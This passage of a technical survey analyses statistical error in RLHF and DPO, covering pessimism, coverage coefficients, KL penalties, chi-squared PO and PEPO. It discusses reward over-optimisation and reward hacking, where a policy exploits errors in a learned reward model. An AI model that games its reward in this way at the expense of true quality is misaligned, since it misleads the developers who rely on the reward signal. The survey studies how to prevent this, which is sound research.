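The same steps for the greedy policy give the bound $w\,c(\pi^\star) + w\,c(\hat\pi)$. In the example, $c(\hat\pi)$ is about $\sqrt n$ when the label is misleading, which cancels the $1/\sqrt n$ in $w$. Pessimism removes the $w\,c(\hat\pi)$ term, so the data need to cover only the best policy. The theorem also holds with any other policy in place of $\pi^\star$, so even if the best policy is poorly covered, the pessimistic policy is nearly as good as the best well-covered one.

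The guarantee depends on the reference vector, though. Zhu and colleagues suggest using the most common feature vector in the data, which here is B's because it appears in every comparison. Measured from B, the well-covered responses are A and B, so the pessimistic policy would always pick one of them and give up at least 1.0. The bound still holds because D's coefficient is then about $\sqrt n$, but it is vacuous. The labels show that A beats B and that D beats C, but they hardly connect the two pairs, so the outcome depends on which pair supplies the reference.

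### A matching lower bound

Theorem 3.10 shows that no method can do much better. For any Λ of at least 2, Zhu and colleagues construct a family of problems in which the best policy has a coverage coefficient of at most Λ. If $n$ exceeds a constant times $d\Lambda^2$, every method falls short of the best policy's reward by at least order $\Lambda\sqrt{d/n}$ on at least one of these problems. The upper bound has the same order, apart from a factor $1/\gamma$ for the score range.

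The construction uses $d/3$ prompts with three responses each. Most labels compare the second response with the third, and only a fraction $2/\Lambda^2$ compare the first with the third. The first response is either better or worse than the second by a small amount $\Delta$. Only $6n/(d\Lambda^2)$ labels per prompt help show whether it is better or worse, and by the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality these are too few to do so reliably if $\Delta$ is of order $\Lambda\sqrt{d/n}$. A method that guesses wrong on a constant fraction of prompts loses score of order $\Lambda\sqrt{d/n}$ on average.

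### Why staying close to a reference policy helps

Neither the confidence set nor the worst case is practical to compute for a neural network. Developers usually train the policy with a penalty for moving away from the reference policy $\pi_0$, which Zhu and colleagues interpret as a rough form of pessimism. The policy is now a probability distribution over responses, and training maximises

$$J_\eta(\pi) = E_\pi[\hat r] - \frac1\eta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0).$$

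A small η means a strong penalty. The solution multiplies each response's probability under the reference policy $\pi_0$ by $e^{\eta\hat r}$ and rescales the results to sum to one. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) emphasises that if all scores lie between 0 and 1, no response becomes more than $e^\eta$ times as likely as it was under $\pi_0$. With η = 2, the limit is about 7.4. So if annotators compared samples from the reference policy, the trained policy cannot concentrate on responses that were almost absent from the data.

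The protection weakens if the labelled pairs do not come from the reference policy. For example, a reference policy that gives each of the four responses probability ¼ has an average true score of −0.45. If the single label misleads the fit, training with η = 1 lowers the average to −0.74. This is still better than always picking A, but more labels on A and B do not help.

### From 1/√n to 1/n

Pessimism without a penalty gives a suboptimality of order $1/\sqrt n$. Early analyses of the penalised objective found the same rate because they bounded the penalised suboptimality by the size of the reward errors. Since 2024, theorists have shown that it shrinks with the square of those errors. For one prompt, let $\pi^\star_\eta$ be the best penalised policy under the true scores. Substituting its formula into the objective gives

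$$J_\eta(\pi^\star_\eta) - J_\eta(\hat\pi) = \frac1\eta\,\mathrm{KL}(\hat\pi\,\|\,\pi^\star_\eta) \approx \frac\eta2\,\mathrm{Var}(\hat r - r^\star),$$

with the expectation in $J_\eta$ now taken over true scores. The approximation holds for small errors, and the variance is over responses drawn from $\pi^\star_\eta$. Adding a constant to every fitted score leaves the variance unchanged, so comparisons, which reveal only score gaps, provide enough information.

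Suppose two responses are equally likely under $\pi^\star_\eta$ and the estimated reward gap between them is off by 0.1. With $\eta = 1$, the penalised suboptimality is about 0.001, whereas a greedy policy could lose up to 0.1 in reward. Halving the error divides the penalised suboptimality by four and the greedy policy's worst-case loss by two. Mean squared error falls as $1/n$, so the penalised suboptimality does too.

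Zhao, Ye and colleagues proved the first result of this kind in *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* (2024). Their method trains a preliminary policy on labeled responses from the reference policy, collects labels on the preliminary policy's responses, and refits the reward model to both sets. The data must cover every response, meaning that any two reward models that agree on average under the reference policy also agree on each response, up to a shift that depends only on the prompt. For a linear model, this condition bounds the square of the coverage coefficient for every response. For Bradley–Terry labels, the number of labels required in each stage includes a factor of $e^B$, where $B$ is the largest reward.

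Two papers from 2025 weakened the coverage condition. *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2025) combined the KL penalty with pessimistic scores and needed coverage only of the best penalised policy. It also proved that the number of labels must grow in proportion to the largest ratio between that policy's probability for a response and the reference policy's. For penalties with stronger curvature than KL, such as the chi-squared divergence, it reached the $1/n$ rate without pessimism or a coverage condition. Wu and colleagues kept the KL penalty but used the plain maximum-likelihood reward model, without pessimism. The limit of $e^\eta$ on probability ratios replaces pessimism, but it also enters the bound as a factor, which is 2.7 at η = 1 and 22,000 at η = 10.

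Ji, Di and colleagues (2026), in *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization*, worked out when the fast rate stops. They study $S$ prompts with $A$ possible responses each and numerical ratings instead of comparisons. From each response's average rating, their algorithm subtracts

$$\sqrt{\frac{4\ln(2SA/\delta)}{N}},$$

where $N$ is the number of ratings for that response. This is a concentration margin of the kind Hoeffding's bound gives, so rarely rated responses lose the most.

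The table omits constants, logarithms and the size of the reward class. $D$ measures coverage of every response, $D_\star$ measures coverage of the best penalised policy, and ρ is the largest probability ratio between that policy and the reference.

| Analysis | Feedback | Coverage condition | Penalised suboptimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues (2024) | Comparisons or ratings | Every response | $\eta/n$, after a first stage of $\eta^2D^2$ labels |
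| Zhao and colleagues (2025) | Ratings, extended to comparisons | Best penalised policy | $\eta D_\star^2/n$ |
| Wu and colleagues | Comparisons | Implied by the penalty | $\eta e^\eta/n$ |
| Ji and colleagues | Ratings | Best penalised policy | Smaller of $\eta SA\rho/n$ and $\sqrt{SA\rho/n}$ |

For one prompt with 100 responses, ρ = 2 and 20,000 ratings, the last row gives 0.01 at η = 1. The value rises to 0.1 at η = 10 and stays there for weaker penalties. Ji and colleagues prove lower bounds that match both parts up to logarithms. In *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability*, Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern for the forward KL penalty, which measures the divergence from the reference policy to the trained one. The rate is again fast when the penalty is strong and slow when it is weak.

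The faster rate applies to the distance from the best *penalised* policy, so it does not mean that a penalised policy finds the best response with fewer labels. The best penalised policy may itself fall short of the highest true score by up to $\ln(1/q)/\eta$ for a prompt whose best response has probability $q$ under the reference policy. A larger $\eta$ reduces this shortfall but increases the $\eta/n$ term. The sum of the two is smallest when $\eta$ is of order $\sqrt n$, and it is then of order $1/\sqrt n$ again. The fast rate matters most to a developer who would want the policy to stay near the reference policy even if the reward model were perfect.

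### Over-optimisation in experiments

In 2022, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured what happens when a policy optimises an imperfect reward model. They used a large fixed "gold" reward model in place of human annotators and trained smaller proxy models on its preferences. As a policy moved away from the reference policy, the gold score first rose roughly with the square root of the KL divergence and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, a 2025 survey, measures over-optimisation by the gap between the two scores.

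Random error alone does not explain the fall. If the true scores and the proxy's errors are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, the best of $N$ responses by proxy score gains about 71% as much true score as the best by true score, and the gain keeps growing with $N$. A fall requires errors that are larger, or have heavier tails, among unusual responses. Stronger optimisation reaches more of the responses that the labels did not cover. In the example with 1,000 responses at the start of this section, ten random samples include at least one bad response about 10% of the time, and 500 samples nearly always do.

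The 2022 experiments also varied the number of comparisons, but the researchers found no clean formula for its effect. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* proposes one. In its theoretical model, responses have independent normal scores with standard deviation $s$, and each response is a suitable answer to a given prompt with probability $q$. With $n$ comparisons and a KL budget of $K$, no method can raise the average true score by more than

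$$s\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\ln(1+2qn)\}}.$$

The KL budget $K$ limits the gain because choosing the best of $N$ samples uses a KL divergence of about $\ln N - 1$. For $N = 1{,}000$, the formula allows a gain of up to $3.4s$, and a perfect judge would achieve $3.2s$. The number of comparisons also limits the gain, because $n$ labels involve at most $2n$ responses and provide no information about the others. A developer should therefore let $K$ grow with $\ln n$, which for best-of-$N$ selection means increasing $N$ in proportion to $n$.

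The experiments test the dependence on $n$. For each proxy model, the researchers selected the best of $N$ responses to each of 128 new prompts, with $N$ up to 8,192, and recorded the highest average gold score over all $N$. For the smallest proxy with noiseless labels, a straight line in $\sqrt{\ln n}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak, compared with 99.0% for $\ln n$, 80% for $\sqrt n$ and 57% for $n$. The tests could not distinguish the two logarithmic formulas for this proxy, but $\sqrt{\ln n}$ fit better in the tests for the two larger proxies with noiseless labels. Drawing the labels from the Bradley–Terry model reversed about a third of them, but the peak still followed the same curve, with slightly more scatter.

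If the formula holds, more labels reduce the problem of over-optimisation only slowly. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises $\sqrt{\ln n}$ by 40%. However, finding the best $N$ required the gold scores, which a developer with only human labels doesn't have, and the experiment did not train a policy by reinforcement learning.

*Direct Post-Training Preference Alignment for Multi-Agent Motion Generation Models Using Implicit Feedback* (2025) reports that with half a ranking per training example, moving away from the reference model made performance worse. More preference data improved performance at the same KL divergence, but performance still eventually fell as the model moved further from the reference.

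Researchers have also tried to apply pessimism to neural reward models by training several and lowering the scores of responses on which they disagree. Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues found in 2023 that such ensembles reduce reward hacking but do not eliminate it. Models trained on the same labels can share the same mistake. In the four-response example, every member of an ensemble fitted to the full dataset would learn from the same misleading label and rank A or B first.

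## Estimation error in direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, replaces reward modelling and policy training with a single step that fits the policy to the Bradley–Terry likelihood.

### Deriving the loss

Start from the penalised objective of the previous section, with β = 1/η as the strength of the penalty:

$$J(\pi) = E_\pi[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0).$$

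For a given prompt $x$, define the reweighted policy

$$\pi_r(y|x) = \frac{\pi_0(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y}\pi_0(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Taking logarithms and solving for the score gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi_r(y|x)}{\pi_0(y|x)} + \beta\log Z(x).$$

If we substitute this into the objective, the reference policy cancels and

$$J(\pi) = \beta\log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_r).$$

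The divergence is zero only when $\pi = \pi_r$, so the reweighted policy is the best one.

The formula for $r$ also works in reverse, assigning every policy π an implicit score, $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_0)$. The term $\beta\log Z(x)$ depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when we compare two responses to the same prompt. This is fortunate, because computing $Z(x)$ would require a sum over every possible response. Inserting the implicit scores into the logistic loss gives the DPO loss:

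$$\ell(\pi) = \sum_{i=1}^n\log\left(1+\exp\left\{-\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_i^+|x_i)}{\pi_0(y_i^+|x_i)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_i^-|x_i)}{\pi_0(y_i^-|x_i)}\right]\right\}\right).$$

Suppose the policies a developer can train are exactly the reweighted policies of some class of reward models. Then DPO returns the same policy as fitting a reward model by maximum likelihood and then solving the penalised problem exactly. The earlier bounds on score gaps also apply to DPO's implicit gaps, with the number of policies replacing the number of reward models.

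### How a weak penalty amplifies errors

An error of $e$ in a score gap becomes an error of $e/\beta$ in the log of the ratio of the two responses' probabilities. The table shows the effect of an error of 0.3, which is typical for a gap measured with about 45 labels on an evenly matched pair.

| β | Error in the log-ratio | Factor in relative probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 1.3 |
| 0.1 | 3 | 20 |
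| 0.05 | 6 | 400 |
| 0.005 | 60 | 10²⁶ |

*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) treats β = 0.05 as a standard setting for DPO. Keeping the standard error of the log-ratio at 0.5 for an evenly matched pair takes $16/\beta^2$ direct labels, which is 16 labels at β = 1 and 6,400 at β = 0.05.

These factors describe how much the policy's behaviour changes, and the loss in true score can be much smaller. Suppose A is better than B by 0.15, the fit puts B ahead by 0.15, and the reference policy produces both equally often. At β = 0.1 the trained policy gives B 82% of the time, instead of the 18% it would with the true scores, but this lowers the average true score by only about 0.1. Amplification does more damage when the fit is wrong by several units, as it can be for responses that the labels barely cover.

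### DPO against reward modelling

*Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) compares DPO with reward modelling followed by reinforcement learning. A response's score is a weighted sum of $d_R$ features, and the logarithm of its probability is a weighted sum of $d_P$ features plus a constant that depends on the prompt. True scores lie between 0 and 1, annotators follow the Bradley–Terry model, and both methods solve their optimisation problems exactly. The DPO result also requires that the policy features can express any score the reward features can.

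Leaving out constants, logarithms and coverage, the distance from the best penalised policy is

$$\sqrt{\frac{d_R}{n}}\ \text{ for reward modelling}, \qquad \frac{d_P}{\beta n}\ \text{ for DPO}.$$

With 10,000 labels and 100 reward features, the bound for reward modelling is 0.1 at every β. The bound for DPO varies widely:

| β | DPO, 100 policy features | DPO, 1,000 policy features |
|---|---|---|
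| 1 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 10 |

A bound of 1 or more is uninformative, because no policy can lose more than 1. A large β makes the DPO bound small, but the penalty then keeps the policy further from the highest-scoring responses. Nika and colleagues recommend β of order $\sqrt{d_P/n}$, which makes the DPO bound $\sqrt{d_P/n}$. The bounds for the two methods then differ only in the dimension they depend on, and reward modelling has the smaller bound when scores are simpler than policies. Their bounds for gradient descent also favour reward modelling. The optimisation error shrinks by a factor of $1-\beta/n$ per step in the DPO bound and $1-1/n$ in the bound for the reward fit, so at β = 0.1 DPO needs about ten times as many steps.

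Nika and colleagues conclude that when the dimensions are equal, reward modelling does better with few labels and DPO does better with many. This conclusion reflects the bounds more than the methods. If the two feature sets are identical and the reference policy belongs to the same class, each set of score weights corresponds to one set of policy weights. Apart from limits on the size of the weights, both methods then return the same policy for every $n$. The analyses in the previous section also proved the $1/n$ rate for penalised policies trained on a reward model, so the rate is not specific to DPO.

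The comparison changes when no weighted sum of the reward features equals the true score. If the best one is wrong by up to ε on some response, the bound for reward modelling gains a term of 2ε that remains however many labels are collected. For DPO, the extra term is the smaller of 2ε and a multiple of $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\|\pi^\star)$, where $\pi_\theta$ is the best policy in the class and $\pi^\star$ is the best penalised policy overall. Nika and colleagues note that the DPO term vanishes if β shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$ and the divergence stays bounded.

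The result depends on the second condition, which can easily fail. By the identity for $J$ above, $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\|\pi^\star)$ is exactly the gap in penalised score between $\pi^\star$ and $\pi_\theta$. If the class contains no good policy, the divergence grows like $1/\beta$ as $\beta$ shrinks, so the product does not vanish. The paper's main text has no experiments showing how often this happens.

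### When the policy class is too small

Even with unlimited labels, DPO can be wrong if its policies cannot express the true scores. Suppose a policy has one adjustable number, θ, and gives three responses A, B and C probabilities proportional to 1, $e^\theta$ and $e^{2\theta}$. Let the reference policy have θ = 0, and let β = 1. The implicit score gap is θ for both B over A and C over B. If the true scores are 0, 1 and −3, the true gaps are 1 and −4, and no single θ can match both.

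If 90% of the labels compare A with B and the rest compare B with C, the best fit satisfies

$$\sigma(\theta) = 0.9\,\sigma(1) + 0.1\,\sigma(-4) = 0.66,$$

which gives θ = 0.66. The worst response, C, now has a probability of 56%, and the average true score falls from −0.67 under the reference policy to −1.40. A reward model with a free score for each response would recover all the gaps from the same labels. Maximising the penalised objective over the same one-number policies would then give θ = −0.82 and an average score of −0.09.

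The result also depends on which pairs the annotators saw. If the labels were split evenly between the two pairs, DPO would give θ = −0.51, and A would be the most likely response instead of C.

*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) analyses this problem for general policy classes. In its proof, DPO's target is the set of scores, among those the policy class can express, that minimises

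$$\sum_{x,a,b} n_{x,a,b}\,\mathrm{KL}\bigl(p^\star_{x,a,b}\,\|\,p_{x,a,b}\bigr).$$

Here $n_{x,a,b}$ is the number of comparisons of $a$ with $b$ on prompt $x$, and the two probabilities are the true and implied win probabilities. If the class can express the true scores, the minimum is zero and the counts do not affect the target. Otherwise, a pair with more comparisons has more influence on the target, as in the example.

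The proof also shows which scores a policy can express near the reference. If the policy has parameters θ and the reference has parameters $\theta_0$, the implicit score is approximately

$$\beta\,\nabla\log\pi_{\theta_0}(a|x)\cdot(\theta-\theta_0).$$

DPO is therefore close to a linear reward model whose features are the gradients of the log-probabilities. The approximation improves as β grows, because the fitted scores stay within a fixed distance of zero at every β. When β is large, a small change in the parameters is enough to produce these scores, so the neglected curvature matters less. This argument assumes that the scores vary smoothly with the parameters.

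Nika and colleagues favour DPO when the reward model is too simple, whereas in the three-response example it is the policy class that is too simple. A developer who trains only a small adapter on a frozen language model, but uses a large separate reward model, is closer to the three-response example.

### Other losses for the same labels

Like the fitted gap between two scores, the log-ratio that minimises the DPO loss for a unanimous pair is infinite. Identity preference optimization (IPO), by Mohammad Azar and colleagues, uses a squared loss instead. With $\rho$ for the bracket in the DPO loss, each label contributes

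$$\left(\rho - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2,$$

so a unanimous pair stops at a log-ratio of $1/(2\beta)$. At β = 0.1 this limits the change in relative probability to a factor of about 150. The squared loss also keeps the same curvature at every gap, while the logistic loss is nearly flat when one response is far ahead.

The drawback is that IPO does not estimate Bradley–Terry scores. For a pair with win probability $p$, the expected loss is smallest at $\rho = (2p-1)/(2\beta)$, and these values do not add along a chain of comparisons as score differences do. If A beats B and B beats C with probability 0.88 each, $2p-1$ is 0.76 for both pairs. The sum is 1.52, but $2p-1$ cannot exceed 1 for any pair. The mismatch is small when all the score gaps are small.

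Ratings can supply information that labels on lopsided pairs lack. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (Viano, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) adds a term to the DPO loss that pulls the implicit gap towards the difference between two numerical ratings. Viano and colleagues assume that this difference equals the true gap plus normal noise with variance $V$, independent of the label. The information about the gap from one comparison is then $p(1-p)+1/V$. At $p = 0.99$ and $V = 1$, the rating supplies about 100 times as much as the label. They also prove that accurate ratings remove the exponential dependence on the score range from their bounds. In their tests on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the two best methods used both labels and ratings.

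Another line of work studies how often the scores have the right sign rather than how accurate they are. *Can DPO Learn Diverse Human Values?* (2024) defines the "reward margin" as the gap in implicit reward between the chosen and the rejected response, and examines the chance that it is negative on a new pair. It analyses a finite number of gradient steps rather than assuming a perfect fit, and the loss stays within a constant factor of its starting value during those steps.

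The simplest case, one gradient step for a log-linear policy, shows why stopping early makes the analysis easier. All the log-ratios start at zero, so every label pulls with the same strength. The step moves the weights in the direction of $\bar z$, the average of the feature differences $z_i$ between chosen and rejected responses. A new pair with feature difference $z$ gets a positive margin exactly when $\bar z\cdot z > 0$. This is an average of $n$ independent terms. If the feature differences have length at most 1, Hoeffding's bound gives

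$$P(\bar z\cdot z\le 0) \le e^{-n\mu^2/2},$$

where μ > 0 is the expected value of $z_i\cdot z$. With μ = 0.1, about 600 labels bring the chance of a wrong sign below 5%, whatever the number of features. Diverse preferences lower μ. If only a tenth of the training pairs bear on the new pair and the rest are orthogonal to it, μ is ten times smaller, and Bernstein's bound requires roughly ten times as many labels. The argument fails once training has moved the log-ratios far from zero, because the pulls are then unequal and depend on the labels.

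### Responses outside the data

The DPO loss depends only on the ratio between the probabilities of the chosen and the rejected response. Suppose the reference policy gives each of them a probability of 0.02. A policy that gives them 0.03 and 0.01 has the same loss as one that gives them 0.0003 and 0.0001. The second policy puts more than 99.9% of its probability on other responses, and if none of them appear in the data, the loss contains no information about their quality. A trained network's probabilities for these responses depend on how it generalises from the labelled pairs.

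DPO's loss comes from an objective with a KL penalty, but the loss does not penalise every move away from the reference. *Generalized Preference Optimization* (2024) shows this by expanding a family of losses around the reference policy. For DPO, the expansion is

$$\log(1+e^{-\beta\rho}) \approx \ln 2 - \frac{\beta}{2}\rho + \frac{\beta^2}{8}\rho^2.$$

The linear term rewards the policy for favouring the chosen response, and the squared term penalises movement away from the reference. Both are averages over the labelled pairs, whereas the KL penalty is an average over the responses the policy produces. A policy can therefore move far from the reference on responses outside the data without increasing the squared term.

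The loss can also be low when the policy still prefers the rejected response. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) describes DPO as a smooth version of a ranking loss whose target margin is the reference policy's log-ratio for the pair, so the target is negative whenever that log-ratio is. Suppose the reference gives the chosen response a probability of 0.01 and the rejected one 0.20. If training changes these to 0.05 and 0.10, the loss at β = 1 falls from 0.69 to 0.10, although the rejected response is still twice as likely. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* treats this as a failure and proposes losses whose target margin is never negative. However, it is not an estimation error, because the log-ratio has risen by 2.3, which is the optimal change under the penalised objective if the true gap is 2.3 and β is 1. A developer who wants the chosen response to be more likely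 than the rejected one can lower β, but this increases amplification.

### How χPO changes the objective

Huang and colleagues replace the KL penalty with a stronger one. Their starting point is the way errors carry over from the reference policy to another policy. Let $e$ be the error in a fitted score gap, and let ε be its root-mean-square size when both responses come from the reference policy. If one response comes from π instead, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

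$$E_\pi|e| = E_{\pi_0}\left[\frac{\pi}{\pi_0}|e|\right] \le \varepsilon\sqrt{C(\pi)}, \qquad C(\pi) = E_\pi\left[\frac{\pi}{\pi_0}\right].$$

The quantity $C(\pi)$ is a coverage coefficient based on probability ratios. It is 1 for the reference policy and $1/q$ for a policy that always gives a response with reference probability $q$. It also equals 1 plus twice the chi-squared divergence, as Huang and colleagues define it. Subtracting β times that divergence from the objective therefore penalises the factor that multiplies the error. However far the policy moves, the error it can exploit is limited, because

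$$\varepsilon\sqrt{C} - \frac{\beta}{2}C \le \frac{\varepsilon^2}{2\beta}.$$

The penalty also lowers the value of a good policy $\pi^\star$ under the objective by up to order $\beta C(\pi^\star)$. Balancing the two losses gives β of order $\varepsilon/\sqrt{C(\pi^\star)}$ and a total loss of order $\varepsilon\sqrt{C(\pi^\star)}$. As with the pessimistic method in the previous section, this total does not depend on the coverage of the trained policy.

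To turn this into a loss like DPO's, Huang and colleagues also keep a KL penalty in their method, χPO, so that no response the reference policy can produce gets a probability of exactly zero. The relationship between the best policy and the score then stays invertible. With $z = \pi/\pi_0$, the implicit score changes from $\beta\log z$ to $\beta(z+\log z)$, and the only other change to the loss is a limit on the size of the gaps. For large $z$ the new score grows in proportion to $z$ instead of $\log z$, so a high score raises a response's probability much less. If the scores range from 0 to $R$, the probability can grow by a factor of order at most $1+R/\beta$, compared with $e^{R/\beta}$ for DPO. With $R = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, these are 11 and about 22,000.

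Their Theorem 3.1 bounds the loss of true score relative to any policy $\pi^\star$. If β suits that policy, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the loss is at most of order

$$V e^{2R}\sqrt{\frac{C(\pi^\star)\ln(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}}.$$

Here $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies in the class and $V$ is the largest implicit gap. The theorem assumes that the class contains the best policy under the mixed penalty, that annotators follow the Bradley–Terry model, and that both responses in every pair come from the reference policy. The factor $e^{2R}$ multiplies the number of labels needed by about 160,000 at $R = 3$. The more direct conversion from Hellinger distance to score gaps, described for neural reward models, would reduce that multiplier to a few hundred. As with neural reward models, $\ln|\Pi|$ makes the bound too large to use for an actual language model.

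An example by Huang and colleagues shows the difference between the penalties. The reference policy chooses $a_0$ with probability ½, $a_1$ and $a_2$ with probability $1/(2n)$ each, and $a_3$ otherwise. The true scores of the four responses are ½, 1, 0 and 0, in that order. The only alternative in the reward class swaps the scores of $a_1$ and $a_2$. In about 14% of datasets, neither $a_1$ nor $a_2$ appears, so the two sets of scores fit the labels equally well. If the fit then picks the wrong set, the trained policy favours $a_2$, whose true score is 0. The table gives the loss of true score relative to always choosing $a_0$, for $n = 1{,}000$ and the wrong fit.

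| β | DPO | χPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.003 |
| 0.10 | 0.067 | 0.021 |
| 0.15 | 0.030 | 0.068 |
| 0.20 | 0.043 | 0.105 |

At β = 0.05, DPO gives $a_2$ 96% of the time and χPO 0.5% of the time. DPO does better than χPO at larger β because χPO stays too close to the reference there, but DPO's best result is about ten times worse than χPO's. At small β in this example, DPO also lowers the probability of every response in the data, including the chosen ones.

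The experiments used summaries of Reddit posts, a language model with one billion parameters, and GPT-4o as the judge. The table gives the win rate against a baseline, with standard errors between 0.2 and 3.9 points.

| β | Passes over the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
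| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

DPO collapses when the penalty is weak, as expected from the amplification argument, but χPO does not. With each method at its best setting, the win rates differ by 0.7 points, which is within the noise. The same β also gives a stronger pull towards the reference in χPO, because χPO adds a second penalty. The results show that χPO is less sensitive to a poor choice of β or to long training, but not that it produces better summaries than a well-tuned DPO run.

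### When the source of the responses is unknown

The χPO theorem assumes that the compared responses come from the reference policy, which is often false in practice. The responses in the UltraFeedback dataset, for example, come from many language models, including GPT-4, whose probabilities outsiders cannot compute. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method called PEPO that does not need these probabilities.

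PEPO splits the labels into $L$ equal parts and trains one DPO-like policy on each. It centres each policy's implicit scores for a prompt, using labels that the policy did not train on, and gives every response the lowest score that any of the $L$ policies assigns to it. The final policy is the reference policy reweighted by these scores. For the theorem, each policy also treats a response as if it had lost two extra comparisons. For example, seven wins out of ten become seven out of twelve, and the estimated gap falls from 0.85 to 0.34.

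Taking the lowest score works because independent mistakes rarely coincide. If each policy overestimates a gap with probability at most ¾, all $L$ of them do so with probability at most $(3/4)^L$. With $S$ prompts and $A$ possible responses to each, the theorem uses

$$L = \left\lceil\tfrac72\ln\frac{SA^2}{\delta}\right\rceil.$$

Theorem 3.3 of Barla and colleagues then bounds the penalised loss relative to any policy $\pi^\star$. Leaving out logarithms and powers of $R$, the bound is the smaller of

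$$\sqrt{\frac{C^\star e^R SA^2}{n}} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{C^\star_\infty e^R SA^2}{\beta n}.$$

$C^\star$ is the coverage coefficient of $\pi^\star$ with the unknown data distribution in place of the reference policy, and $C^\star_\infty$ is the largest ratio between the two probabilities. The developer needs neither number to run the method. The theorem covers only the tabular case, in which each prompt-response pair has its own parameter and nothing learned from one prompt carries over to another. The number of labels must then exceed $SA^2$, which rules out open-ended text. Barla and colleagues call extending the theorem to general policy classes the most important open question.

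They trained models of 7 to 34 billion parameters on UltraFeedback and measured the win rate against the starting model on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of general instructions. DPO's win rate rose for the first few passes over the data and then dropped sharply. Stopping at the lowest validation loss did not select the best checkpoint. PEPO's win rate rose and stayed level once $L$ was large enough. The table gives each method's best result over training.

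| Model | PEPO | χPO | DPO with a supervised term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | 76.1% | 70.7% | 69.7% |
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 87.2% | 82.8% | 72.4% |

The gaps between PEPO and χPO are several times the standard errors of about 1.5 points, but the theorem explains them only loosely. The experiments used two or three policies, while the formula requires 67 for 1,000 prompts with 100 responses each and δ = 0.05. Increasing the number of policies, $L$, leaves fewer labels for each, which lowered the win rate on two of the models. The tested version also combines the policies one token at a time to approximate the lowest score for a whole response. Sampling from the exact policy gave a higher win rate but was slower. Both versions output a rule for combining several models, so a developer cannot use the result as the starting point for further training.

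Barla and colleagues class IPO and Agarwal and colleagues' 2025 work on losses with better curvature as heuristic remedies for over-optimisation. Such losses sometimes help, but they lack a guarantee of this kind.

### The coverage conditions compared

The guarantees differ mainly in what the labelled responses must cover. Viano and colleagues state a bound for DPO that contains $C_{\max}$, the largest coverage coefficient of any policy in the class. They credit it to Theorem 3.1 of Huang and colleagues, which is about χPO, but the Cauchy–Schwarz step above gives a bound of the same form for DPO. The table shows the number of labels needed for a loss of ε relative to $\pi^\star$, omitting constants and logarithms of $n$ and δ.

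| Method | Source of the responses | Policies | Labels | Score-range factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | May be unknown | General class | $C_{\max}\ln\lvert\Pi\rvert/\varepsilon^2$ | $e^{4R}$ |
| χPO, β suited to $\pi^\star$ | Reference policy | General class | $C^\star\ln\lvert\Pi\rvert/\varepsilon^2$ | $e^{4R}$ |
| χPO, β chosen without knowing $C^\star$ | Reference policy | General class | $(C^\star)^2\ln\lvert\Pi\rvert/\varepsilon^2$ | $e^{4R}$ |
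| PEPO | May be unknown | Tabular | $C^\star SA^2/\varepsilon^2$ | $e^R$ |

Adding a supervised term that raises the probability of responses from a well-covered policy also replaces $C_{\max}$ with the coverage of $\pi^\star$, but only if the policy class is convex. Language models do not form a convex class, and Huang and colleagues construct a case in which the method fails without convexity.

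Even coverage of a single policy can be demanding. By Jensen's inequality, $C(\pi)$ is at least $e^{\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_0)}$, so a policy 10 nats from the reference has a coefficient of at least 22,000. A policy that always gives the same 100-token answer, with an average reference probability of one half per token, has a coefficient of about 10³⁰. The theorems can therefore guarantee competitive performance only against policies within a few nats of the one that generated the data.

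## Choosing which comparisons to label

Every bound so far depends on which responses annotators compared. Developers usually control this, since they choose the prompts, the responses to show and when to stop collecting labels. They can use the same bounds to find where the next label would reduce the error most.

### Stopping when one response is far enough ahead

Suppose annotators vote one at a time on a single pair, and the team stops as soon as either response leads by $k$ votes. Let A be the better response and $p$ the probability that an annotator prefers it, so that $p/(1-p) = e^{\Delta}$ with $\Delta > 0$. A's lead $D$ is then a random walk that starts at 0, rises by 1 with probability $p$ and falls by 1 with probability $1-p$.

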